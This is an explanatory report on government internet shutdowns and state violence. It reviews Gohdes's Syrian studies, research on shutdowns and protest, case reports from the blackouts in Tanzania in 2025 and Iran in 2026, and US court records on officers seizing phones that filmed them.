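According to Lagonsin, Cloudflare's *What Took the Internet Offline in Q3 2026* (2026) lists 49 disruptions from July to September. Governments ordered 19 of them, power failures caused 14 and natural disasters caused five. Exam-related shutdowns in Iraq made up 18 of the 19 government-ordered disruptions. Ohlsen's *Natural disasters and government interference* reports that exam shutdowns were also the most frequent kind in the previous quarter, when they took place in Sudan.

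These quarterly figures can fall sharply even when the shutdowns themselves change little. Williams (2026) reports in *Cloudflare reports sharp global fall in shutdowns, outages* that Cloudflare tracked only one government-ordered shutdown in the last three months of 2025. Access Now found that at least one was in effect every day of that year. Both can be right, because Cloudflare looks for departures from expected traffic, and the expected traffic from a region that has been offline for a year is zero.

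Access Now counted 75 shutdowns that continued from 2025 into 2026, in 33 countries, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier. Many of these may be platform blocks, which leave the rest of the internet working. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, October 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns increase each year as perpetrators try to disconnect whole populations permanently. The blackout on Annobón is an example.

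Access Now currently runs a dashboard of ongoing shutdowns, but it can be hard to tell when a shutdown has ended. CircleID's *Access Now Documents Years-Long Internet Shutdowns Across Conflict Regions*, a summary of the October research, explains that war may have wrecked the phone masts, service may return for only a few hours or in a few towns, and an official announcement may come long before people can use the connection. Tigray had more than two years of disruption during Ethiopia's civil war and now faces renewed restrictions. The end date can be uncertain even for a national shutdown. Ohlsen dates the return of national access in Iran to the second quarter of 2026, while the Internet Society's August study still describes the shutdown there as ongoing.

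## Statistical studies of shutdowns, state violence and protest

Researchers could compare killings in the Syrian civil war on days with and without internet because several groups were listing the dead while the government cut access. Most of the country's internet access ran through one state-owned company, so the government could disconnect everyone at once, and it did so several times. Gohdes based a series of studies on these records.

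### Killings around national blackouts

Syrian rebels used their phones to plan attacks, warn each other about troop movements and locate military targets. Gohdes (2015) argued in *Pulling the plug* that a government planning an offensive therefore gains from cutting the network for a few days. If so, killings should rise just before and during a blackout. She tested this using daily counts of documented killings by the government between March 2011 and September 2013.

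In *War in the age of the smartphone*, Kelberg estimates how far the number of killings around a blackout departs from the number expected. Because deaths in a war come in waves, she predicts each day's count from earlier days, giving the most recent ones the most weight, rather than using an average day as the baseline. Killings were 26.3% higher than predicted on the day before a blackout, 8.6% higher during it, and almost 47% higher over the whole time window. In a province where 40 deaths were expected each day, that would mean about 51 on the day before and 43 on a blackout day. The increase was largest where government forces were fighting armed opponents.

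Gohdes also checked whether the pattern might be a coincidence. In EFF's interview *Research Shows Internet Shutdowns and State Violence Go Hand in Hand* (2015), she described moving each blackout to a false date up to 30 days earlier or later and repeating the analysis. She found no effect at the false dates, but probably would have found one at some of them if the war had been getting worse in the weeks around each blackout. Killings also did not rise after blackouts, which counts against the idea that outages provoked protests that the government then put down by force.

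Gohdes counts seven nationwide shutdowns between 2011 and 2014, so her 2015 estimates rest on seven events at most, even though they use 31 months of daily data. The government may not have caused one of the shutdowns. Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, suggested that the outage of November 2012 followed a failed American attempt to infiltrate Syrian networks. Gohdes's results held when she removed that outage. With so few events, though, one unusually bloody offensive could still change the averages considerably.

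### Estimating deaths that are on no list

Those figures cover only documented killings. If a blackout also stops people from reporting deaths, the documented count could fall on days when killing increases. Gohdes therefore used multiple systems estimation, which infers the number of undocumented killings from the overlap between lists of documented ones.

Suppose two groups, working separately, compile lists of 300 and 200 names, and 60 people appear on both lists.

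1. The first group found 60 of the 200 people on the second list, or 30%.
2. If the second list is a fair sample of all the dead, the first group also found about 30% of all the dead.
3. Its 300 names are therefore about 30% of the total, which makes the total about 1,000. The general formula is (300 × 200) ÷ 60.
4. The two lists together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different people.
5. About 560 people are on neither list.

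The second step is the risky one. If both groups relied on the same hospital for names, they would share more of them, perhaps 100 instead of 60. The formula would then give a total of 600, leaving out most of the people missing from both lists. Missed matches have the opposite effect. If misspelt names stopped researchers from recognising 10 of the 60 shared people, the estimate would rise to 1,200. With three or more lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between them, which they cannot do with two.

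The technique also misses deaths that had no chance of appearing on any list. If another 400 people had died in a besieged village that neither group could reach, the lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 1,000.

Gohdes used such estimates to find that underreporting did not change systematically on days without internet, which is her main evidence against concealment. But if a blackout stopped every group from recording deaths in the same place at once, the estimates could miss those deaths for the same reason they could miss the deaths in the village. The estimates also depend on lists that groups kept compiling long after each outage. A death that activists could report only three weeks later still counts as documented, even if the delay kept it out of the news when foreign governments were deciding how to respond.

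Kelberg's second argument against concealment is that killings rose on the day before blackouts, which perhaps would not happen if the regime were cutting the network to hide an atrocity. This argument is weaker than the estimate, because a rise in killings one day gives the government a reason to cut the network the next.

### Targeted and indiscriminate killing

National blackouts were rare, but internet access varied constantly across Syria's 14 governorates (provinces). Damascus and Latakia stayed largely connected, while other governorates had long restrictions. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) used this variation to study how the government killed people as well as how many it killed.

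She argues that governments face a trade-off. A government that leaves the internet on can read what its opponents write and locate them, which helps it target individuals. If it turns the internet off, its opponents struggle to organise, but it loses that intelligence and has to use violence less selectively. She therefore expects killings to be more targeted when internet access is high and more indiscriminate when it is low.

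To test this, she needed to know which killings were targeted. The records briefly described each death. Words such as "arrest", "tortured", "executed" or "defector" pointed to a targeted killing, while "shelling", "bombing" or "child" pointed to an untargeted one. She labelled a sample by hand, trained a text classifier on it, and used the classifier to sort more than 60,000 records. She rated internet service in each governorate as full, frequent, sporadic or absent.

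In *Information Control & State Repression*, a conference talk on an earlier version of the work, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings was targeted where home broadband was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was none. The 2020 article also found that more access went with more targeted killing, and less access with more indiscriminate violence.

However, the share of killings that are targeted can fall even if the number of targeted killings does not. In a governorate with 100 targeted and 300 untargeted killings, a quarter are targeted. If heavier shelling triples the untargeted killings and the targeted killings stay at 100, the share drops to 10%. The proportions in the talk are therefore not enough to tell whether a government loses the ability to find particular people when it shuts down the internet.

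Territorial control is another complication, because it could explain both the shutdowns and the indiscriminate attacks. An army can arrest and torture people only where it can reach them, and it shells places it does not hold. Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes (2020) note in *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* that shutdowns were more frequent in opposition-held areas and coincided more often there with indiscriminate offensives. Gohdes has some evidence that territorial control does not explain everything. Digital surveillance mattered less where the regime already had informants and troops on the ground, as we would expect if surveillance itself had some effect. She also allows that the regime may have rewarded loyal areas with better access.

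The descriptions of the killings are another difficulty. Neighbours can report shelling they heard, but only someone who saw the body can report that its hands were tied. If people in disconnected areas found it harder to pass on such details, the classifier would have counted too few targeted killings there. This might explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

The Syrian results suggest that an open network is less favorable to accountability than the theory of shutdowns alone would imply. When witnesses can upload videos, security services can also identify them. A government that leaves the internet on may therefore still kill its critics, and do so more precisely.

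### Iran and the worldwide comparison

Gohdes's 2023 book, *Repression in the Digital Age*, extends the argument to Iran and then worldwide. In her summary for the University of Copenhagen's Mary Center, she writes that Iran's shutdown of November 2019 accompanied mass repression "intended to cover up violence by security forces". It was also meant to frighten witnesses into censoring themselves after the connection returned. This account can be reconciled with the Syrian finding, which seems to be the opposite. The early count of the Iranian dead was far too low, and Amnesty International needed six months to identify more than 304 of them. The Syrian test would miss a delay of that kind. Iran's protesters were also mostly unarmed, so the government had less military reason to cut the network.

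Dabbagh (2025), in a review of Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age*, attributes to Gohdes the view that Syria's shutdowns effectively shielded atrocities from scrutiny. Gohdes's 2015 estimates do not support that view for the national blackouts.

The worldwide part of the book finds that nationwide disruptions go with higher levels of state-ordered repression. *Repression in the digital age* (Gohdes 2014), the dissertation from which the book grew, reached the same result. The correlation is useful mainly as a check that Syria is not an exception. It does not isolate an effect of shutdowns, because the governments that own the only cable out of the country are often the same ones that torture prisoners. Gohdes cites an estimate that 71 countries, including Iran, had fewer than ten internet service providers in 2011. A government with so few providers to contact can easily order a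 blackout, and it may have been abusing its citizens for decades before they had phones.

### Do shutdowns stop protests?

Research on protest asks a different question, namely whether cutting the network achieves what governments usually want from it. Here the findings conflict.

Navid Hassanpour's *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (2014) examines Egypt, where the government cut off almost all internet and mobile phone service on 28 January 2011. It argues that the shutdown made the uprising worse for the regime. People who had paid little attention to the protests noticed them, others went outside to find out what was happening, and protests that had been concentrated in Tahrir Square spread across Cairo.

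Part of the argument uses a threshold model, in which each person joins a protest once a large enough share of the people they can see have joined. Suppose everyone in a city of 10,000 will join once 10% of the people they can see are protesting, and 200 people are already out. With full connection, everyone sees that 2% are protesting and stays at home. If 100 of the protesters live in one district of 500 people and the network goes down, residents of that district see only their neighbors, 20% of whom are protesting, and they join. More information can keep people at home if it reveals how few others are protesting.

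Egypt is only one case, and organisers had already called a large demonstration for Friday 28 January. The government had good reason to expect a crowd that day whether or not the phones worked.

Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) covers more events, because Indian officials order so many local shutdowns. (A bandh is a general strike.) Rydzak tracked protests day by day in Indian states during 2016 and found that violent protest increased under blackouts, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. The proposed explanation is that peaceful marches take much more coordination than riots, so people without a network turn from marching to rioting. A later study of African shutdowns by Rydzak, Karanja and Opiyo, *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (2020), found that protests often continued despite the shutdowns.

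Uganda adopted a measure milder than a shutdown. From 1 July 2018 the government charged people 200 shillings a day, about five US cents, to use any of more than 50 social media applications. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019), in *Taxing dissent*, estimated the tax's effect with a synthetic control. They combined other African countries, chiefly Rwanda, Kenya and Ghana, into a weighted average that tracked Uganda closely before the tax, and used it to estimate what would have happened in Uganda without the tax. The estimated effect is the difference between Uganda and this average after 1 July. They repeated the procedure for every other country, none of which had the tax, to learn how large a difference might arise by chance.

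| Outcome after Uganda's tax | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Active Twitter users | −13% |
| New Twitter accounts | −20% |
| Tweets mentioning collective action | +31% |
| Recorded protests and riots | +47% |

Poorer and less frequent users left Twitter in greater numbers. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld suggest two reasons protest still grew. The tax was visible to everyone at once, which may have given opponents something to rally around, and more than 30% of the tweets about collective action in the first ten days contained the word "tax". The users who stayed may also have been more political than those who left. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld could not separate these explanations or rule out other changes at the time, and they studied only the short run.

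The same law also taxed mobile money transfers, on which many Ugandans depend, and people may march against a tax because they dislike paying it, not because they object to censorship. The Ugandan result is therefore better evidence about unpopular taxes than about shutdowns, although the drop in users shows how easily a government can reduce the number of people on a platform.

By contrast, *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) found fewer protests in countries where the government was more able to shut down the internet. The study covers 125 countries from 2000 to 2019 and counts protests of at least 50 people against a state or its policies. A one-unit increase on the scale of shutdown ability, roughly one standard deviation, was associated with about 16% fewer protests, other things being equal (coefficient −0.18; 95% interval about 7% to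 24% fewer). Among 26 European countries there was no clear effect.

That study does not show that shutdowns reduce protest. Its variable rates a government's capacity to shut down the internet, so a country can score highly without ever having done it. The model also has no control for how democratic a country is, only for whether its regime changed that year. Autocracies usually have more power over telecommunications and fewer people willing to demonstrate, and this alone could produce the result. The relationship may also be unstable. When Ruohonen splits countries by political polarisation, the coefficient is −0.95 where polarisation is low and −0.03, or practically zero, where it is high.

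### Why the findings disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Ruohonen measured a standing power over a whole year, so a two-day blackout would hardly change the result. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld measured a small daily charge, and Hassanpour a sudden total cut. There is no reason to expect these to have the same effect.

The effect of a blackout may also vary with the type of opponent. An armed group that needs to attack three checkpoints at once depends on its phones, and Gohdes's results suggest that Syria's government exploited this. A crowd of angry neighbours needs much less planning. A blackout could therefore weaken rebels and enlarge a riot in the same week, so a study that counted only one of the two would be incomplete.

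Protest counts are also probably too low during shutdowns, because datasets rely heavily on news reports and reporters find it harder to learn about protests when the network is down. Studies that find more protest during blackouts have therefore probably underestimated the increase, and some of any measured decrease may be due to unreported protests. No protest study discussed here corrects for this as Gohdes did for undocumented killings, though researchers could try to do so with overlapping lists of protests.

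Commentators sometimes claim, without any such comparison, that a shutdown backfired. Fulcrum's *When Digital Repression Backfires* argues that disconnection hardened feeling against Myanmar's junta. V-Dem, a research institute that rates democracies, argues in a policy brief that the shutdown of nearly three weeks during the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2018 election fuelled unrest. Both claims are plausible, but the junta was also bombing its citizens and the Congolese election was contentious anyway, which could also explain the anger and unrest.

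### Which came first

Governments tend to cut the network when they already expect trouble. This is the most serious objection to nearly all this work, and it also weakens OHCHR's inference from violence after shutdowns. Dabbagh raises it against Gohdes's book, noting that in Iran violence reportedly escalated in some areas before the national shutdown was complete, and that Syria's shutdowns may have been precautions against expected uprisings.

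A hypothetical example shows how much deadlier blackout days can look even when blackouts cause no deaths. Over 1,000 days of war, an army kills 40 people on each of 900 ordinary days and 60 on each of 100 days of attack. The government cuts the internet on half the days of attack and never otherwise. Blackout days then average 60 deaths and all other days about 41, a 46% difference that almost exactly matches the increase Gohdes found.

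Gohdes told EFF that she "wouldn't argue that the increase in violence is directly caused" by a shutdown, and described blackouts as one tool in a larger campaign. Her false-date test makes it unlikely that a slow worsening of the war produced the pattern, but it cannot distinguish a blackout that helps an offensive from one that merely accompanies it, because both would coincide with the offensive.

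The other designs protect against the objection to different degrees.

| Study | What the design helps to rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Gohdes on regional access in Syria | Differences between Syria and other countries | The army cut off areas that it already meant to bomb |
| Hassanpour on Egypt | Very little, with one event | The planned Friday protest would have grown anyway |
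| Rydzak on India | Lasting differences between states, since protests are followed daily | Officials correctly predicted which protests would turn violent |
| Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld on Uganda | Trends that Uganda shared with similar countries | Growing opposition, or the tax on mobile money |
| Ruohonen on 125 countries | Worldwide changes from year to year | Autocracies have both more control and fewer protests |

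Residents of a town under threat can treat a blackout that reliably precedes an airstrike as a warning whatever caused it, as people in Tamu had learned. The objection matters more to a court or network operator deciding whether to resist a shutdown order, because they need to know whether keeping the network on would save anyone, and the correlations do not settle that.

A better test would use shutdowns whose dates are unrelated to expected violence, such as those imposed during school exams, which follow the education ministry's timetable. Researchers could compare killings during Iraq's or Sudan's exam shutdowns with killings in the same hours on nearby days, and use overlapping lists of deaths to estimate how many went unrecorded in each period. Exam shutdowns usually last only a few hours, so researchers would learn little from them about a blackout of several weeks, in which phones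 run out of credit, witnesses flee and bodies disappear.

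## Case reports from blackouts in Tanzania and Iran

Researchers can use statistics to test whether killings rise around a blackout, but they need case reports to trace what happened to a single video or body. The case reports from the blackouts in Tanzania in 2025 and Iran in 2026 are unusually detailed because journalists, rights groups and network engineers dated many of the events to the day and some to the minute.

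### Tanzania, 29 October to 4 November 2025

Tanzanians voted on 29 October without the main opposition leader on the ballot. Tundu Lissu had been in custody since April on a treason charge, and the authorities had barred his party, Chadema, from the election. Protests broke out soon after the polls opened. Around 9:30, with voting still under way, internet traffic fell by more than 90%, according to Cloudflare data cited by Access Now. Neither the government nor the internet providers explained the drop. Tanzanians had seen similar cuts before. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) counts eight shutdowns in the country in 2025, two of them during the election period.

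The best-documented killings took place that afternoon in the northern city of Arusha. In the CNN investigation *‘Oh my God, this is our Tanzania’*, Mezzofiore, Madowo and Davey-Attlee reconstructed them from several phone videos. About ten armed police officers confronted a group of young men at an intersection, and one protester appears to have thrown a rock. Two minutes later the crowd was running from gunfire, and a bullet hit a pregnant woman in the back. Minutes after that, police shot a man in the head from at least 95 metres away.

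| Date and local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October, 7:00 | Polls open, and protests start soon afterwards |
| 29 October, during voting | Internet traffic collapses |
| 29 October, 15:29 | Police in Arusha shoot the woman as she runs away |
| 30 October | The connection recovers briefly, then fails again |
| 2 November | Earliest posting date of the videos that Amnesty International verified |
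| 2–5 November | Somebody digs up ground beside a cemetery in Dar es Salaam |
| 3 November, after 17:00 | Traffic starts to recover |
| 4 November | Dozens of videos of the violence begin to appear online |

The blackout began hours before the Arusha shootings, so it cannot have been a reaction to footage of them. That timing fits a government trying to stop a crowd, but a government that expected to shoot people would also have cut the network first. The authorities' later actions look more like concealment. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on the Nationwide Internet Shutdown in Tanzania* reports that they threatened people who shared images and that X stayed blocked after general access returned.

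The delay also meant that very little footage could reach voters, courts or foreign observers before officials declared that President Samia Suluhu Hassan had won 98% of the vote. The election commission had promised results within three days, and the blackout lasted five days and six hours, according to the Internet Society.

People kept recording on their phones throughout the blackout, and a few clips got out. Amnesty's earliest verified video went online on 2 November, a day before access returned, which supports the activist Maria Sarungi's account of sending footage in small batches.

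Hospitals were a less reliable source of documentation. One health worker in Dar es Salaam told Amnesty International that officers made staff hand over at least five badly wounded patients, who were still bleeding and wore Chadema clothing. He never saw them again. Other wounded people left hospital early or stayed away because they feared arrest, so their injuries may not appear in any medical record.

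The police also collected bodies. Friends of Stephano China, who was 19, went to a mortuary in the border town of Tunduma the day after his death, and hospital officials told them that officers had taken all the bodies. The family of Daudi Ndone, 38, searched mortuaries in Dar es Salaam for more than a week, then buried his clothes and a photograph.

### Checking the footage

Investigators had to establish where, when and how each video was filmed. They compared buildings and roads in the footage with maps and satellite images to find the location. To date the video of the Arusha shooting, CNN obtained the original file and read its metadata, the details a phone stores with a recording. Social media platforms usually strip out metadata, so a copy that has passed through several accounts is much harder to date.

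Investigators also analysed the sound of the gunshots. A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a phone near its path records the crack of its shock wave before the boom of the gun, and the gap grows with distance from the gun. If a bullet averages 800 metres per second and sound travels at 340, a gap of 0.19 seconds puts the gun about 112 metres away. Rob Maher, an audio specialist at Montana State University, calculated that distance for the shot that hit the woman, and it matched the position of the police in the video. For the BBC's *How Tanzania police crushed election protests with lethal force*, the audio investigators Earshot used these shock waves to show that police had fired live rounds, since rubber bullets rarely travel faster than sound.

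One of the most damaging videos shows bodies covering the floor of the morgue at Mwananyamala Hospital in Dar es Salaam. The health ministry called it false, but CNN matched it to the hospital, and Amnesty counted at least 70 bodies in it. A woman also recognised her brother among them. He had died on the balcony of his own home, the authorities had removed his body, and she had been searching the city's mortuaries for him since 1 November. A forger would have needed to know what the missing man looked like.

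The evidence for mass graves is less conclusive. Satellite images show that someone disturbed the soil about 60 metres from the existing graves at Kondo cemetery between 2 and 5 November. Rights groups and two local sources told CNN that protesters' bodies are buried there, but only an excavation could confirm this.

A shutdown can do lasting damage to evidence even when the phone and the file survive. Deutsche Welle's reporters, whose work allAfrica republished in October 2026, analysed dozens of videos and obtained a leaked police report. They could not establish the place or publication date of every video, since people had released some late because of the blackout, or anonymously for fear of reprisals.

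### How many died in Tanzania

Officials at first disputed that anyone had died. A diplomatic source told the BBC there was credible evidence of at least 500 deaths, and Chatham House's *Tanzania's election violence* (2025) put the toll at around 1,000, also based on diplomatic sources. The press-freedom group CPJ found estimates ranging from several hundred to 3,000. Opposition politicians and rights groups still say thousands died, according to AFP's *A year after Tanzania's bloody election, government critics live in fear* (2026).

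The official death toll of 518 comes from a commission that Hassan appointed in November 2025, led by retired chief justice Mohamed Chande Othman. The Citizen's *Commission* reports that the commissioners interviewed 80 doctors and specialists and used post-mortem examinations and hospital records. Most of the dead had gunshot wounds, and 21 were children.

Othman acknowledged that the toll could be higher, because some families had buried relatives without taking them to a morgue or reporting the death. The method is also weak because it depends largely on hospitals and mortuaries, where officers had told staff not to record what they saw and had taken bodies away. The commission would probably miss those victims because of the suppression it was investigating. The closeness of 518 to the diplomat's 500 does not confirm either number, since both may have come from the same hospitals.

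The government has not published the commission's full report, so outsiders cannot compare its cases with lists kept by families or rights groups. They would need that comparison to estimate how many deaths are missing from both.

### Two commissions and no prosecutions

Othman delivered the commission's findings on 23 April 2026, almost six months after the killings. Reuters' *Tanzania inquiry says over 500 killed in last year's election violence* (2026) called them the first official acknowledgement of the scale of the violence. Christopher's *Tanzania's October 29 violence was planned, coordinated and financed, says commission* (2026) reports that the commission also concluded that the unrest was planned and financed and involved trained people. The commission named no perpetrators, and the opposition dismissed its work as a "whitewash", according to DW's *Tanzania's opposition criticizes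 'whitewashing' of violence* (2026).

Othman passed on testimony that officers had shot people in their homes and shops. But Human Rights Watch objected that he had not properly assessed whether the security forces acted lawfully and had left that to a further investigation.

In August 2026 Hassan opened another inquiry, led by the retired judge Shaban Lila. Lila told reporters that Othman's commission had mainly examined the nature and extent of the violence, while his would identify those who planned, incited, financed or carried it out (Tanzania Daily News, via allAfrica). Its mandate also covers excessive force and the whereabouts of missing people. Said (2026) reported in *Commission of Inquiry completes collecting evidences in Dar after meetings with residents* that its members had finished collecting evidence in Dar es Salaam by 27 October. The commission has 150 days from late August,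 so it should finish around late January 2027.

In a statement that allAfrica republished, Amnesty International found that a year after the vote the authorities had not opened a criminal investigation of any official. The authorities were meanwhile using counterterrorism laws against critics. Ibrahim Myovella, a Chadema youth leader on bail over the protests, disappeared with two friends in April 2026 after reporting to a police station as his bail required. The authorities deny having held them.

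Officials who had disputed that anyone died offered condolences about two weeks after the election, when the delayed footage was circulating, and later accepted a toll of more than 500. The footage probably contributed to these concessions, although UN officials and African institutions were also pressing the government. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee cited CNN's work when it demanded an independent investigation. None of this led to the punishment of anyone who fired or gave an order.

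### How Iran disconnected in January 2026

Iran's government needed the cooperation of only a few companies to shut down the internet. Nearly all the country's foreign traffic passes through one state-owned firm, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), and the state directly or indirectly controls the main phone operators. The government has also built a domestic intranet, the National Information Network. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compares the shutdowns since 2019 using public measurements and traffic data from a foreign carrier.

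| Shutdown | Duration | Main method | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, protests | About 6 days | Withdrawing routes | Some domestic services |
| September 2022, protests | About 2 weeks, some 100 hours in total | Cutting mobile networks at night | Fixed lines |
| June 2025, war with Israel | About 2 weeks | Filtering at the national gateway | Selected domestic services, and partial foreign access for millions |
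| January 2026, protests | About 10 days before the first signs of recovery | Filtering at the national gateway | At first almost nothing, not even the domestic network |
| From 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes | 88 days | Apparently as in June 2025 | About 1% of normal connectivity after a day |

In January the government cut communications much less selectively than before. The nightly cuts of 2022 had spared offices, and in June 2025 some domestic services kept running. This time the authorities also cut the domestic network, landlines and the privileged SIM cards of people normally exempt from censorship. The government could have hidden events from foreigners without cutting neighbours off from each other, so it probably also wanted to stop people from organising.

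The national blackout followed more than a week of local cuts. From 29 December, users in Tehran and several provincial cities reported outages and severe slowdowns, concentrated in protest areas and business districts. These cuts hardly showed in national totals, but Cloudflare's data contained a subtler sign. Traffic that appeared to come from people fell to about 35% of its peak by 4 January, while the share from automated software grew. Software keeps retrying a page that will not load after a person would give up. A public holiday on 2 January may explain part of the drop.

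On 8 January TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes at 11:42 UTC. Few users would have noticed, because those routes carried less than 1% of Iran's incoming traffic. Ordinary traffic started to collapse at 16:30 UTC (8 p.m. in Tehran) and had almost stopped by 18:45 UTC. About 98% of Iran's older IPv4 address space was still announced to other networks, but filters at the border were discarding the traffic. An observer who checked only routes would have thought the country was online, but IODA's probes got almost no replies.

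### Who got back online

Traffic returned briefly on 18 January, then fell again. A stronger recovery began on 26 January, but volumes reached only about a quarter of their earlier level. The government had switched from blocking listed services to allowing only approved ones.

The list of services officials were willing to restore included Google search, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT, PlayStation and Google Maps. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X still required tools to get round the censorship, and WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was now blocked. Sending a video to a relative abroad was therefore harder than playing an online game or looking up a street.

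Some people could apply for more internet access. Under a trial scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to "misuse" the connection. A witness who used such a connection to send out footage would be easy to trace.

The partial return of internet access lasted 33 days. Iran went offline again at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, as the United States and Israel began military operations against it. The war gave the government other reasons to disconnect, and in June 2025 it had said it was guarding against cyberattacks. The motive for this shutdown is less clear than the motive for the January one, though either shutdown would stop evidence from leaving the country.

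*Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that traffic reached 40% of its 2026 high on 26 May. In June, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) described a gradual restoration, but users told Habibinia (2026), in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, that speeds had fallen further and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN. In August, *اختلال گسترده اینترنت؛ «باز چه خوابی برای ما دیده‌اند؟»* (Gooya News, 2026) published complaints that connections were too slow to open Google. Some users blamed power cuts. One wrote that only people with "Internet Pro", an unrestricted service reserved for certain groups, could connect properly, at ten times the cost.

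Observers disagree about when the shutdown ended, possibly because traffic recovered well before ordinary people could use the same services as before.

### Iran's disputed death toll

Rosson and Anthonio cite figures from the Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a rights group based in the United States, which by 12 February had confirmed 7,002 killings and was still investigating more than 11,730 other cases. If every open case were a separate killing, the total would exceed 18,700, but some may be duplicates or involve people who were detained and survived. Rosson and Anthonio describe these as deaths under the cover of the shutdown, but the count appears to cover the whole period of unrest, which began before 8 January.

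The government published its own list of the dead around the start of February, and rights groups said the true toll was far higher. Because the list gives names and not just a total, relatives can see whether a dead person is on it, and researchers can match it against other lists. Researchers would still need to know how each list was made. If officials left out people whose deaths embarrassed them, the resulting small overlap with HRANA's cases would make any estimate based on that overlap too high.

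HRANA confirmed its 7,002 cases within five weeks of the blackout's start, far faster than Amnesty had identified the dead after the 2019 shutdown. The blackout did not stop the counting, but more than 60% of HRANA's cases were still open on 12 February, and 16 days later the network went down again. For nearly three months after that, researchers who needed to call a family or ask for a burial certificate could not reach most Iranians online. Bombing would also have displaced witnesses and added new deaths to separate from the earlier ones.

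Accountability has progressed less in Iran than in Tanzania. The Iranian authorities published a list of the dead, conceding that many people had died, but HRANA reported that state television insulted them at the same time.

### What cases can show

A case report can establish a mechanism that a national count would not reveal. Death statistics for Tunduma could not show that police emptied the mortuary, but the people who went there to see Stephano China's body could report what the staff told them. Case reports can also establish the order of events, which helps rule out some explanations. They can preserve evidence of intent too, such as an order to hospital staff not to record what they see, which has few innocent explanations.

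The case reports cannot show how many people would have died with the network on, because the police in Tanzania might have fired on the election-day crowds anyway. They also cannot show how often shutdowns accompany killings, because investigators chose these two cases for their violence. Much of the technical evidence for Iran comes from a few organisations, most of them American, so a change in US funding could leave the next shutdown less well documented.

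Investigators are also more likely to learn of events that someone managed to film. The BBC's verified footage came from three large cities, Dar es Salaam, Mwanza and Arusha. In Mjimwema, witnesses said police had ordered men out of a small cafe and shot them, and a video of 13 bodies helped confirm their account, according to Daily Sabah's *Witnesses say Tanzanian police shot civilians far from election protests*. If the same number of people had died in a village with no video, no hospital and no surviving witness willing to talk, outsiders would have seen no sign of the deaths.

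The woman who recognised her brother in the Mwananyamala footage had lost another brother, reportedly shot dead at home in the Mara region, hundreds of kilometres away. The family has not found his body either. CNN learned of his death because she was already talking to its reporters about the morgue video.

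## Court and press records of seized phones and cameras

CNN could match a body in a Dar es Salaam morgue to a missing man because somebody had filmed inside the building. An officer can suppress such footage without help from a network operator or a platform, by stopping the filming or taking the phone before the video is sent. The United States has the fullest public record of officers doing this, because people who film officers there often sue, judges publish their reasons, and a press-freedom group lists seized cameras.

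### How officers stop a recording

Officers can confiscate a phone, delete what is on it, arrest the person holding it or drive people away by force. Deletion does the most lasting damage if no other copy exists. Christopher Sharp filmed Baltimore police arresting a friend at a racecourse in 2010. He alleged that officers took his phone and erased every video on it, including those of his young son. The city settled his lawsuit for $250,000 in 2014.

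The American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit, *Complaint* (2026), gathers recent accounts from people who filmed or watched federal immigration agents. In Santa Ana, California, in June 2025, a masked agent pointed a handgun at a driver who had lowered a car window to film a raid. In Minneapolis that December, agents pulled Susan Tincher to the ground, detained her for more than five hours, part of that time in shackles, and cut off her wedding ring. These are one side's allegations, although many come from sworn statements.

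An agency can also pursue people after a video is online. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), issued subpoenas to Meta without a judge's approval, seeking information about accounts that reported on ICE. Federal judges temporarily blocked Meta from answering two of them, and the department later withdrew both. The authorities also dropped subpoenas for the YouTube accounts of the journalists Don Lemon and Georgia Fort, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of incidents involving journalists. Withdrawing a subpoena protects that account holder without producing a court ruling that could protect others.

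Agents sometimes identify people on the spot. A Minnesota woman said an agent addressed her by name in January 2026 and told her they had "facial recognition". Three days later, she learned that she had lost her fast-track airport screening. The timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it.

### The right to record

The US Supreme Court has not ruled directly on whether the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, covers filming the police. Federal appeals courts have recognized that right one region at a time. In 2007 Boston officers arrested Simon Glik under a state wiretapping law after he filmed them arresting a young man. The First Circuit held in *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) that he had a clearly established right to film, because the First Amendment protects gathering information about officials as well as publishing it. The Seventh Circuit reasoned in 2012 that if a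 state could ban making a recording, it could prevent anyone from publishing it.

A trial judge in Philadelphia ruled that people had a right to film the police only if they did so to express something, such as criticism. The Third Circuit rejected that limit in 2017, partly because the value of a recording may become clear only when somebody watches it later. By 2022 seven of the twelve regional appeals courts had recognised the right to film the police. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, held in 2020 that people may watch the police from a distance if they do not interfere.

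The right to film police has limits. Officers can order someone to step back from an arrest, and filming does not protect a person who blocks a police car. In 2022 Arizona passed a law making it a crime to keep filming within eight feet of officers at work after a warning, but a federal judge blocked it before it took effect.

It is harder to win damages from officers who violate the right to film police, because qualified immunity protects them unless the right was clearly established at the time. Levi Frasier filmed Denver police hitting a suspect in 2014 and sued over what the officers did to get the video. The Tenth Circuit granted them immunity in 2021. Denver had taught its officers that people may film them, but the court held that training does not clearly establish the law.

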